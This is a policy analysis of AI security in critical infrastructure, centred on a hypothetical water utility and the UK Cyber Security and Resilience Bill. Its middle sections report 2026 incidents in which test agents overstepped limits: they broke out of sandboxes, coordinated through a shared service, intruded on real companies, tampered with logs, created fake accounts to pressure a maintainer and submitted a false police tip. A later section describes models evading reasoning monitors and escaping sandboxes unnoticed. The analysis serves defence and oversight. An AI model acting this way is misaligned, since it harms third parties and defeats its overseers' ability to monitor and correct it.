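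Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. But Anthropic won't commit to this unilaterally, because a developer that slows down to protect its models may fall behind others that don't.

Google has a lower target. For misuse risks it now recommends a level called 2+. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this level as SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to consider its security adequate if it matches that of similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all pass with equally weak security.

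OpenAI describes measures such as encrypting the weights and requiring several people to approve access. It has tightened them for GPT-6 Astra, which it says can find and exploit unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the model) among the additions.

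Outside estimates of developers' security levels are rough. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3. *The Hidden AI Frontier* says an exact level is impossible to give, which seems right given how little the developers publish. Developers do have ordinary security lapses. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The contractors didn't reach the weights.

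A water company worried about foreign states therefore can't buy a frontier model from a developer that claims to keep them out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes work on a standard for the top security level, but some of the measures involve new buildings and hardware that take years to plan. A law requiring this level from vendors today would in effect ban hosted frontier models from infrastructure. Operators can already limit the harm that a compromised model can do, so a law could require that instead.

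### A few vendors, and 19 days without two models

Most AI products depend on models made by a few companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI itself designated as critical infrastructure, cites a NIST warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations use the same model and so tend to fail together. The models also depend on a limited number of data centres. The group reports that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

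On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day, probably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

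Late in June the government allowed access for specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, DW reports, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the models' system card. A customer who wanted to replace one vendor's best model with another's newest might therefore have been unable to get either.

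Anthropic's models could go offline again just as quickly. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

Suppose the water company's agent had run on Fable 5, with no fallback, during the 19 days the model was unavailable. The agent handles 60 order changes a day, which would take a human planner six hours at six minutes each. If the company still employed a planner who knew the work, losing the model would be a nuisance. If it had let its planners go and needed a week to bring one back, 420 changes would be waiting by then. Working eight hours a day, the planner could handle 80 changes while 60 new ones arrived, so the backlog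 would shrink by 20 a day. When the model became available again, 180 changes would still be waiting. Some crews would have turned up without the right parts, and some pumps would have missed an inspection, but the water would almost certainly have kept running.

An operator has to compare how long the service can run safely without the AI with how long a replacement would take. If an agent that runs a battery site or responds to intrusions becomes unavailable, the first hour may determine how much damage is done. The order wouldn't have affected the dosing model if that model runs on the company's own computer.

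Replacing a model takes longer than signing a new contract. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so the software firm could have switched to one of those within hours. But resistance to prompt injection varies greatly between models, so the company's test results would no longer apply, and it would have to repeat the tests or run an untested agent. The contract might entitle the company to a refund, but it couldn't oblige Anthropic to break American law.

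### Open-weight models

Some developers publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Once the water company has a copy, neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off. The company's own government could still order it to remove the model, as Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of 5G networks. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill deals with powers of that kind.

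Running the model on its own computers would solve several of the company's other problems. The company could check the file's signature and be sure that nobody changes the model overnight. Plant data would stay on those computers, and the agent would work without an internet connection. The company could also keep one version for as long as the equipment around it lasts, though any weakness discovered later would remain.

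In return, the company takes over the security work that the developer of a hosted model would do. It has to patch the software that runs the model, control who can reach it and watch for misuse. It also loses the developer's filters, such as Anthropic's probes for injected instructions, and would have to find or build something similar. Attackers can download the same weights and practise on them for as long as they like. The company can't tell from the weights what the training data contained, so the model could still contain a hidden trigger. Anyone can also publish an altered copy under a similar name.

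The computers are expensive too. The weights of a model with 120 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 120 gigabytes of memory on their own. A national grid company could afford this, but most small waterworks couldn't. They could pay a local firm to host an open-weight model, though they would again have to trust a host. If the firm fails or a government closes it, another can run exactly the same weights, and most of the old test results still apply.

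An open-weight model may be most useful as a fallback. Extracting a part number and a delivery date from an e-mail doesn't require a frontier model, and the water company can test a small one on years of old e-mails. The company could keep that model on its own server and use it for the agent's reading one day each month, so that staff find out whether it works before they need it.

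## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered real outside systems

During tests in 2026, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into the computer systems of real companies unconnected to the tests. Some developers had set up the tests badly, some models showed poor judgement, and often nobody noticed in time. These developers have far more money and expertise for securing agents than a water company, so their failures are good evidence on whether anyone can deploy such agents securely. An operator that buys an agent relies partly on the developer's ability to keep its agents under control. The operator can't improve the model's judgement, but it decides what the agent can reach and who monitors it.

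### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It ran each agent in a sandbox that was supposed to block access to the internet and to other agents. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages and had an internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used the service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

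METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent a small team to OpenAI for six days, according to the statement republished in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the team found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), a member of the team, writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on any task. They spent the following days trying to make the scoring software accept this method, because they had read online that the software also checked how they found each answer. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version had no such check.

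The shared service and the choice of tasks were both faults in the deployment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses with its public models. When it later added the ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions to a similar test, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

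The model's judgement failed too. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm a real company, but when another agent posted "GO", the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This resembles prompt injection, except that the misleading text came from another agent. Some agents refused to take part.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know about the message board. Cyber Daily reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came six days later. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that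 its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Logs may not be a reliable record of what an agent did. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with their logs, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Operators should therefore store logs where agents can't write to them.

### Anthropic's open connection

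OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic later found a fourth in records the search had missed. All four happened in hacking exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. Claude was told in the instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

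In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. It recognised in every run that the company was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed and ran within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it realised that the target was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

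Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September after an experiment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

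In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave on the real internet.

The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. When it disclosed the first three, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic had built monitoring for its internal coding agents, but for most tests the company reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

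### More cases, some outside hacking tests

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Both developers failed to contain their models, whatever the models' reasoning was. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

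The government tester AISI also had an incident in July, when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it usually did in hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

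Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, with its filters against hacking switched off, attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

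In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form, used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the form was a tip to a police department, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might have information about a homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission was unacceptable.

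The models in these cases had more access to live websites than their tasks needed, and they tended to try to get around restrictions. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### Would existing guidance have prevented them?

Official guidance already covered most of the faults in deployment and detection.

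| Case | Relevant provision | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | ETSI requires limiting a system to the permissions it needs | Might have led OpenAI to copy packages into each sandbox in advance and remove the shared service |
| OpenAI's agents | ETSI recommends analysing logs | Would have helped only if somebody had acted on the warning signs from May |
| Anthropic's four incidents | NCSC and CISA advise restricting connections and checking that a system works as intended | Would have prevented all four |
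| AISI's test | The 2026 guidance on agents wants a person to approve harmful or irreversible actions | Would probably have stopped the attacks, but slowed the test |
| Actions on websites | The same guidance wants human approval and a fixed list of approved tools | Would have stopped the police tip, but perhaps not a workaround that looked like ordinary browsing |

The simplest measure, trying to open an outside website from inside Anthropic's test environment, would have done the most good. It would have revealed the open connection in a minute. OpenAI's case is harder because OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents found flaws nobody knew about. A permissions audit wouldn't have revealed those flaws, but removing the shared service would have made them useless.

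Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. It also wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements about the environment that may be false. The water company could follow the same advice. If the company tells its maintenance agent that the safety-critical pumps are offline and the agent finds them online, the agent may conclude that it is allowed to change their orders. The company should tell the agent not to change those orders, and also block its account from doing so.

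### Monitoring is getting harder

The developers are responding to these incidents mainly with closer monitoring, usually by having one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning. But in December AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

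One problem is that newer models can do more without writing down any reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models leave topics out without being told to.

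AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its runs across the tests. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

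OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads all of it. When Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor found nothing wrong because the model had repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated.

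AISI still considers monitoring useful. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that developers have tightened containment, but detection of lost control hasn't kept pace with what agents can do. This is a reason for the water company to use alarms that don't depend on interpreting a model's intentions. If the maintenance agent should only contact the mail server and the order system, ordinary network software can block any other connection and alert staff to the attempt.

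### How far a utility's agent differs

Most of these agents were unusually capable, had instructions to hack something, and ran without the usual safeguards. A utility's agent would normally have safeguards and do routine work. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied closely. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction supports the same view. The incidents therefore don't suggest that the water company's maintenance agent is likely to break into other companies' systems.

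They do show what can happen when an agent can't finish its task by permitted means, which is common in ordinary work. Suppose a supplier's website requires a login to show a delivery date, and the agent finds an employee's password in an old e-mail. Using the password would be much like the workarounds in Anthropic's October report, which covered internal use as well as tests. The company can reduce this risk by letting the agent mark an order as impossible to complete and pass it to a person. Even if an agent exceeded its limits a hundred times less often than Mythos 5 did in AISI's test, it would still do so about once in 480 runs. The rate for maintenance work is probably far lower, but nobody has published one that an operator could use.

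The reassurance is weakest for agents that defend networks. An incident-response agent does security work, may need wide access, and works on systems that behave strangely because an intruder has altered them. Anthropic gives some partners models with reduced safeguards for defensive work, so an operator's most powerful agent could lack the filters that would have blocked the summer's incidents. An operator that runs an open-weight model has no developer's filters, and OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

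METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also assessing catastrophes far worse than a failed pumping station, so a model that poses little risk of one can still be unsafe to connect to a waterworks. And because capabilities grow with each new model, an operator who finds one model too limited to be dangerous can't assume the same of its replacement.

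## The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Parliament was already considering the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill when the incidents of July 2026 became public, and in October the government added a clause on AI agents to it. The bill strengthens a general duty to secure the computers behind essential services. This makes it the closest Britain has recently come to requiring operators to use only secure AI, though it doesn't impose that requirement.

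The Bill is not yet law. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 (*Explanatory Notes*, 2025), and the House of Lords later amended it. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered those amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to return to the Bill on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on one text before it can become an Act.

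### The duty operators already have

The Bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which came from a European directive and stayed in force after Brexit. According to the UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, the Regulations apply to energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. Organisations covered by the Regulations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to secure the network and information systems their services rely on, and must report incidents that significantly disrupt those services.

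The regulations cover AI without naming it. A network and information system can include software, control systems and the data they use, and the government's examples for a water company include pump controls and water quality monitoring. The imaginary water company's dosing model is clearly part of such a system. The maintenance agent probably is too, since pumps eventually fail without servicing. The status of the assistant that answers questions from manuals is less clear, and would depend on how much the staff rely on it.

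The duty requires operators to manage equipment failure and human error as well as hacking, an approach the government calls "all-hazards". If the dosing model drifted and began shutting the plant down for no reason, the company couldn't excuse itself by showing that nobody had attacked it. But the regulations are mainly about keeping services running, so a wrong dose that leaves every computer and pump working is probably more a matter for the law on drinking water quality.

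Twelve regulators decide what is appropriate and proportionate in their own sectors. In England, the environment department and the Drinking Water Inspectorate share this role for drinking water. Dividing decisions by sector makes less sense for language models than for pumps and railway signals, which have little in common. A hospital and a power company may run agents on the same model, and their regulators could then reach different conclusions about the same weakness.

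The regulations also leave out part of critical national infrastructure. Telecommunications and finance have their own security laws. The government's summary lists food, wastewater and space only as sectors that can use free official guidance. The regulations would therefore require a company that supplies drinking water and treats sewage to secure the AI it uses for drinking water, but not the AI it uses for sewage.

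### Whom the Bill would add

The Bill would extend the regulations to medium and large data centres, large load controllers (which manage the electricity that smart appliances draw), and medium and large managed service providers (which run computer systems for other organisations). A minister told the Lords on 14 July that these providers' deep access to their customers' systems makes them attractive to attackers, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

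The bill would also let regulators designate a supplier as critical. The government's main example is a June 2024 attack on a company that provided pathology services to the National Health Service. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the attack contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals had legal security duties at the time, but their supplier had none under the 2018 regulations.

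The water company's maintenance agent also depends on other firms, and the Bill would treat them very differently.

| Firm | Position under the Bill |
|---|---|
| The water company | Already has duties as an operator |
| The small software firm that sells the agent | Probably outside, unless a regulator designates it as a critical supplier |
| The AI developer whose model the agent uses | Unclear, but a regulator could designate it |
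| The cloud company that hosts the model | Already has duties as a digital service |
| A large British data centre where the model runs | Would get duties for the first time |

So the law would cover the building and the computers more surely than the model running on them. The software firm might count as a managed service provider if it had deep access to the water company's systems. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed counting firms that can change a customer's configuration, install software or exercise administrative control, but not those that sell and support software without such ongoing access. Under his test, the maintenance agent's vendor wouldn't be covered, because the agent only changes orders. A medium-sized firm that ran an incident-response agent with control over the company's network would be covered. This seems like the right distinction.

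Regulators could bring the software firm or the developer under the bill individually by designating it. Lord Ravensdale wanted them to designate a supplier only if its failure would be a systemic risk, and never just because it serves a single operator. Under his proposal, they would have to consider how many operators depend on the supplier, how easily another could replace it, and whether operators could manage the risk through contracts. A frontier developer would probably meet that test. A small firm that sells agents to one water company wouldn't, even if its agent could stop the company's pumps and so mattered a great deal to the people who drink the water.

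Operators currently have to report an incident only after it has caused significant disruption. The Bill would also require them to report breaches that could have a significant impact but haven't yet had one, such as an intruder waiting inside a hospital's systems. They would have to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and inform NCSC at the same time.

None of this is specific to AI. The government's summary, updated on 30 June 2026, mentions AI only as the subject of one of several voluntary codes of practice. The government expects the whole Bill to cost less than £150 million a year. That figure excludes the cost of proving an AI system secure, because the general duty doesn't require such proof.

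### An off switch, a fallback and a code

In January, PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, sent evidence to the Commons committee examining the Bill. Readers can support its proposals without supporting a pause. The proposals concern what it calls autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning, meaning systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit rules. It chose the phrase to exclude the many products sold as AI that pose no new danger.

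PauseAI UK considered shutdown the most important gap. The Bill did not require operators to have the technical ability to disable an AI system, or to have a fallback. An operator without a fallback has a reason to leave a compromised system running, because shutting it down would stop the service. The group therefore wanted operators to have both the ability to disable a system and a fallback in place before a crisis began.

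Requirements to practise working without AI agents would also help ministers, because the Bill would let them direct operators to act against imminent threats to national security. Suppose a minister orders 30 water companies to switch off an agent that an attacker has learned to control. Companies that have practised working without the agent could comply within the hour. The others would have to disobey or switch it off in the middle of an attack without knowing which of their systems depend on it. These requirements are also easy to inspect.

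PauseAI UK also wanted a mandatory code of practice for such systems in critical infrastructure, where the government has so far published only voluntary guidance. A code would help the twelve regulators apply the general duty consistently. But it would have the same weaknesses as the guidance it drew on, which includes some measures that nobody can verify. Parliament could require the off switch and the fallback without waiting for the rest of the code.

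The group's other main concern was that nobody would learn from failures. The regulations judge an incident by the extent of the disruption, the number of users affected, its duration and the area affected. If a hidden instruction makes the maintenance agent cancel a pump inspection, and a planner notices the next morning, all four measures are close to zero. The same agent may be in use at 50 other companies, and none of them will hear about the incident.

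PauseAI UK proposed that operators also report failures of a kind "not previously observed in the relevant sector", even when someone prevented the harm. NCSC would then have 72 hours to pass the technical details to AISI, which had no guaranteed access to such reports. Limiting the duty to new kinds of failure is a flaw, because the first company to suffer the cancelled inspection would have to report it, but the second could say the sector had already seen it. Regulators would then miss the repeat reports they need to tell whether a failure is isolated or recurring. A simpler rule would require a report whenever an AI system takes an action that could have seriously disrupted the service, whether or not the failure is new.

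The group also objected that the Bill requires ministers to report on how the law is working only once every five years, and asked for a report every two years instead. It cited AISI's finding that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete alone doubles about every eight months. If that rate continued, the tasks would become about eight times as long in two years and about 180 times as long in five. Parliament could ask for a report sooner, but a deadline makes it harder for ministers to put one off.

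### Should AI vendors have duties of their own?

In the Lords, several peers tried to place duties directly on vendors. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) lists their proposals as of 26 August. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of digital services in the regulations. In their explanation, they call this a probing amendment, which is meant to make the government explain its text. They wanted to know whether the definition already included language models and agents.

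Those words alone wouldn't have covered the water company's vendor, because the vendor is a small firm and the rules for digital services exempt small firms. Kidron's second amendment would have removed the exemption where the Information Commission, which regulates digital services, or AISI found that a firm's service posed a risk out of proportion to its size. A firm with 20 employees can sell an agent to every waterworks in the country, so its size is a poor measure of the harm it could cause.

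Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough went further and proposed including anyone who creates, distributes or supports software for others. Birt also wanted a register of software vendors who certify their products as safe. A small operator could check the register instead of questioning each vendor. This could work well for claims that somebody can test, such as whether a product still runs when its internet connection fails, but it would work badly for a claim that an agent is safe against prompt injection. A careful vendor couldn't honestly certify that today, but a careless one might, and operators who relied on the register would then choose the careless vendor.

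The government refused to bring AI vendors into the bill's scope as a class. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who tabled the government's amendments in the Lords, had set out part of its position in a written answer in February. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records her saying that existing rules already applied to AI, such as those on data protection, competition, equality and online safety. That is a weak answer for infrastructure, since none of those four sets of rules is mainly about keeping a pump running. The government could make a better argument from the 2018 regulations, which already require the operator to manage the risks of whatever software its service relies on. The operator is also the only one who knows whether an agent schedules fence painting or pump inspections.

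But operators can't manage risks they can't detect. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that the law gives AI developers far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Its inquiry was mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress, but the argument also applies to cyber security. For example, Anthropic's misuse filters were off for its contractors' traffic for eleven months, and no customer could have found this out by taking proportionate measures.

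The committee's principle divides responsibility between the water company and the developer. The water company is best placed to limit the agent's permissions and keep a fallback, while the developer is best placed to secure the weights, test new versions and warn customers about weaknesses. A law that binds only the operator can still limit the damage from a faulty model, but it gives the developer little reason to prevent the fault.

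As a partial remedy, the UK government intends to use later regulations to spell out operators' duties to manage risks from their suppliers, for example through contractual requirements, security checks and continuity plans. This may help small operators most, because they can't negotiate such terms alone. If every operator in Britain had to obtain the same terms, a large vendor would have to offer them or leave the market. If it left, operators would lose the product despite having complied with the law.

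### Powers for AISI, and a last-resort shutdown

Other proposals would have AISI set standards for AI in essential services and inspect whether operators and vendors met them. Twelve regulators can't all hire people who know how to attack a language model, whereas AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. But its access to the newest models depends on developers' co-operation, and in October the minister for AI said that the government had been working with developers and the United States to keep that access. A legal power to inspect would still apply if a developer stopped co-operating, at least where British law can reach the developer.

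Lord Tarassenko proposed a milder amendment that would require digital service providers that rely on an AI product to follow guidance from both the Information Commission and AISI. It changes the part of the regulations about digital services, so as worded it would cover a cloud company but not a water company.

AISI would also have to change how it works, because it mostly tests models before release, and the same model can be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another. An inspector at the water company would need to know which orders affect safety and how long the pumps can run without service, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate is more likely to know this than AISI. AISI could set the tests for models while the existing regulators inspected how operators connect them, so neither would need the other's expertise.

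The proposals also included a last-resort power to shut down an AI system. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the "power to stop" among ten gaps in the regulation of AI. Such a power could disrupt operators who had done nothing wrong, as the American order in June did when it left Anthropic's customers without Fable 5 for 19 days. A British minister who shut down a hosted model would cut off every British operator relying on it.

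That is a good reason to require fallbacks first. If most water companies could run for a month without a particular model, a minister could order them to stop using it on fairly weak evidence of danger, because a mistaken order would only mean some overtime for staff. Without fallbacks, the minister would hesitate even when the evidence was strong.

### Barring a vendor

On 16 June MPs debated a proposed clause requiring a review, within six months, of the risks from foreign state ownership of bodies relevant to these networks (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). In August the government proposed a stronger measure, a potential ban on buying from risky vendors (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, 2026). Ministers would hold the power, which Townsend (2026), in *UK Moves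 to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*, links to a growing number of supply chain attacks.

Lloyd's amendments call these orders "vendor-related directions" and tie them to risks to national security. A direction could bar an operator from using a particular vendor's goods, as Britain did with Huawei's. This is the closest the Bill comes to telling operators which AI they may use. Unlike a rule that allows only secure AI, it leaves every vendor acceptable until a minister names it.

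That approach has clear advantages when a hostile state controls the vendor. Ministers can act on secret intelligence that no operator has, and they don't need to prove that a particular product contains a hidden trigger, which may be impossible. But a direction does not address a poor product from a trustworthy vendor. The water company's agent could obey a malicious e-mail even if its maker were British, honest and trusted by ministers.

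A direction barring a model could also leave an operator having to cover an agent's work at short notice, and a reserve agent would not help if it ran on the same model.

### The clause on losing control of an agent

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the Commons that the government was considering how the Bill could deal with "loss of control risks". Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave three examples of this work: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and understanding AI incidents well enough to share the lessons. Separately, the government was planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm. Nine months earlier, PauseAI UK had asked for reports of near misses.

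The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October, and on 26 October the Lords agreed to a clause about loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Consultation with industry and further regulations will follow, so the clause does not yet give operators definite requirements to comply with.

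Those regulations will have to define losing control. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the maintenance agent cancel an inspection, and a planner restores it an hour later. The company lost control of one decision but not of the agent, which it could have switched off at any time. Or suppose the agent looks up a delivery date using an employee's password that it found in an old e-mail. The order is correct and no pump is at risk, so a definition based on disruption would miss this case, even though it is arguably more worrying than the first because no outsider caused it.

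The focus on agents also leaves out the AI closest to the equipment. The dosing model probably isn't an agent, because it follows no instructions and uses no tools, but a poisoned or drifting dosing model could do more direct harm than a wrong maintenance order. The company would still have its general duty to secure it.

Reporting is also limited in practice because operators can only report incidents they notice, and even Anthropic missed one of its own for months. A water company that keeps its agent's logs but never reads them could report nothing for years and still comply with a 24-hour deadline. A reporting duty would need a monitoring duty alongside it, but ETSI's standard only recommends analysing logs.

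Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects instead that the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she is right, the government has taken powers over the same vendors it declined to place ordinary duties on. Some power over foreign companies is hard to avoid, because the records that explain an agent's behaviour are often on the developer's computers, and an investigator limited to the water company might find only a list of changed orders. But a power to test any company's systems before anything has gone wrong is much wider than such an investigation needs. It would also leave vendors less certain about their obligations than a published list of duties would.

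The power could also be difficult to use against a foreign company. A developer with British offices and customers has reasons to co-operate, but if it has neither, the government's main leverage would be over the operators that buy its products.

### The criticism of 16 November

The Lords' National Resilience Committee published its report three weeks after the Lords agreed to the agent clause. The committee said that the government "appears complacent" and that its legislation was not keeping pace with the threats (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). By then the Bill had been in development for more than five years. The committee wanted ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and ensure that regulators had the resources to enforce it.

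The criticism of the Bill's scope is hard to answer, because the same company's drinking water and sewage works can fall on different sides of the boundary. The Bill would help with resources by letting regulators recover the full cost of this work from the organisations they regulate, which they can't do now. But money alone won't give twelve regulators enough people who understand language models, and inspectors who don't will probably just check paperwork.

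The committee's inquiry was about threats such as cyberattacks from Russia, China and Iran, so its report doesn't judge how the Bill treats AI. Two days after that report, the business committee, which had looked at AI directly, still counted mandatory incident reporting and independent checks of safety claims among the gaps in British law.

### What an operator would have to do

If the Bill passes with the government's additions, the water company's position would be roughly this:

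| Possible duty | Would the company be bound by it? |
|---|---|
| Take proportionate measures to secure AI that the service relies on | Yes, and it already is |
| Report serious incidents within 24 and 72 hours | Yes, once later regulations bring the rule into force |
| Stop using a vendor's goods | Yes, if a minister issues a direction |
| Manage suppliers through contracts, checks and continuity plans | Yes, once the government makes the regulations it has promised |
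| Report that it has lost control of an agent | Depends on regulations under the new clause |
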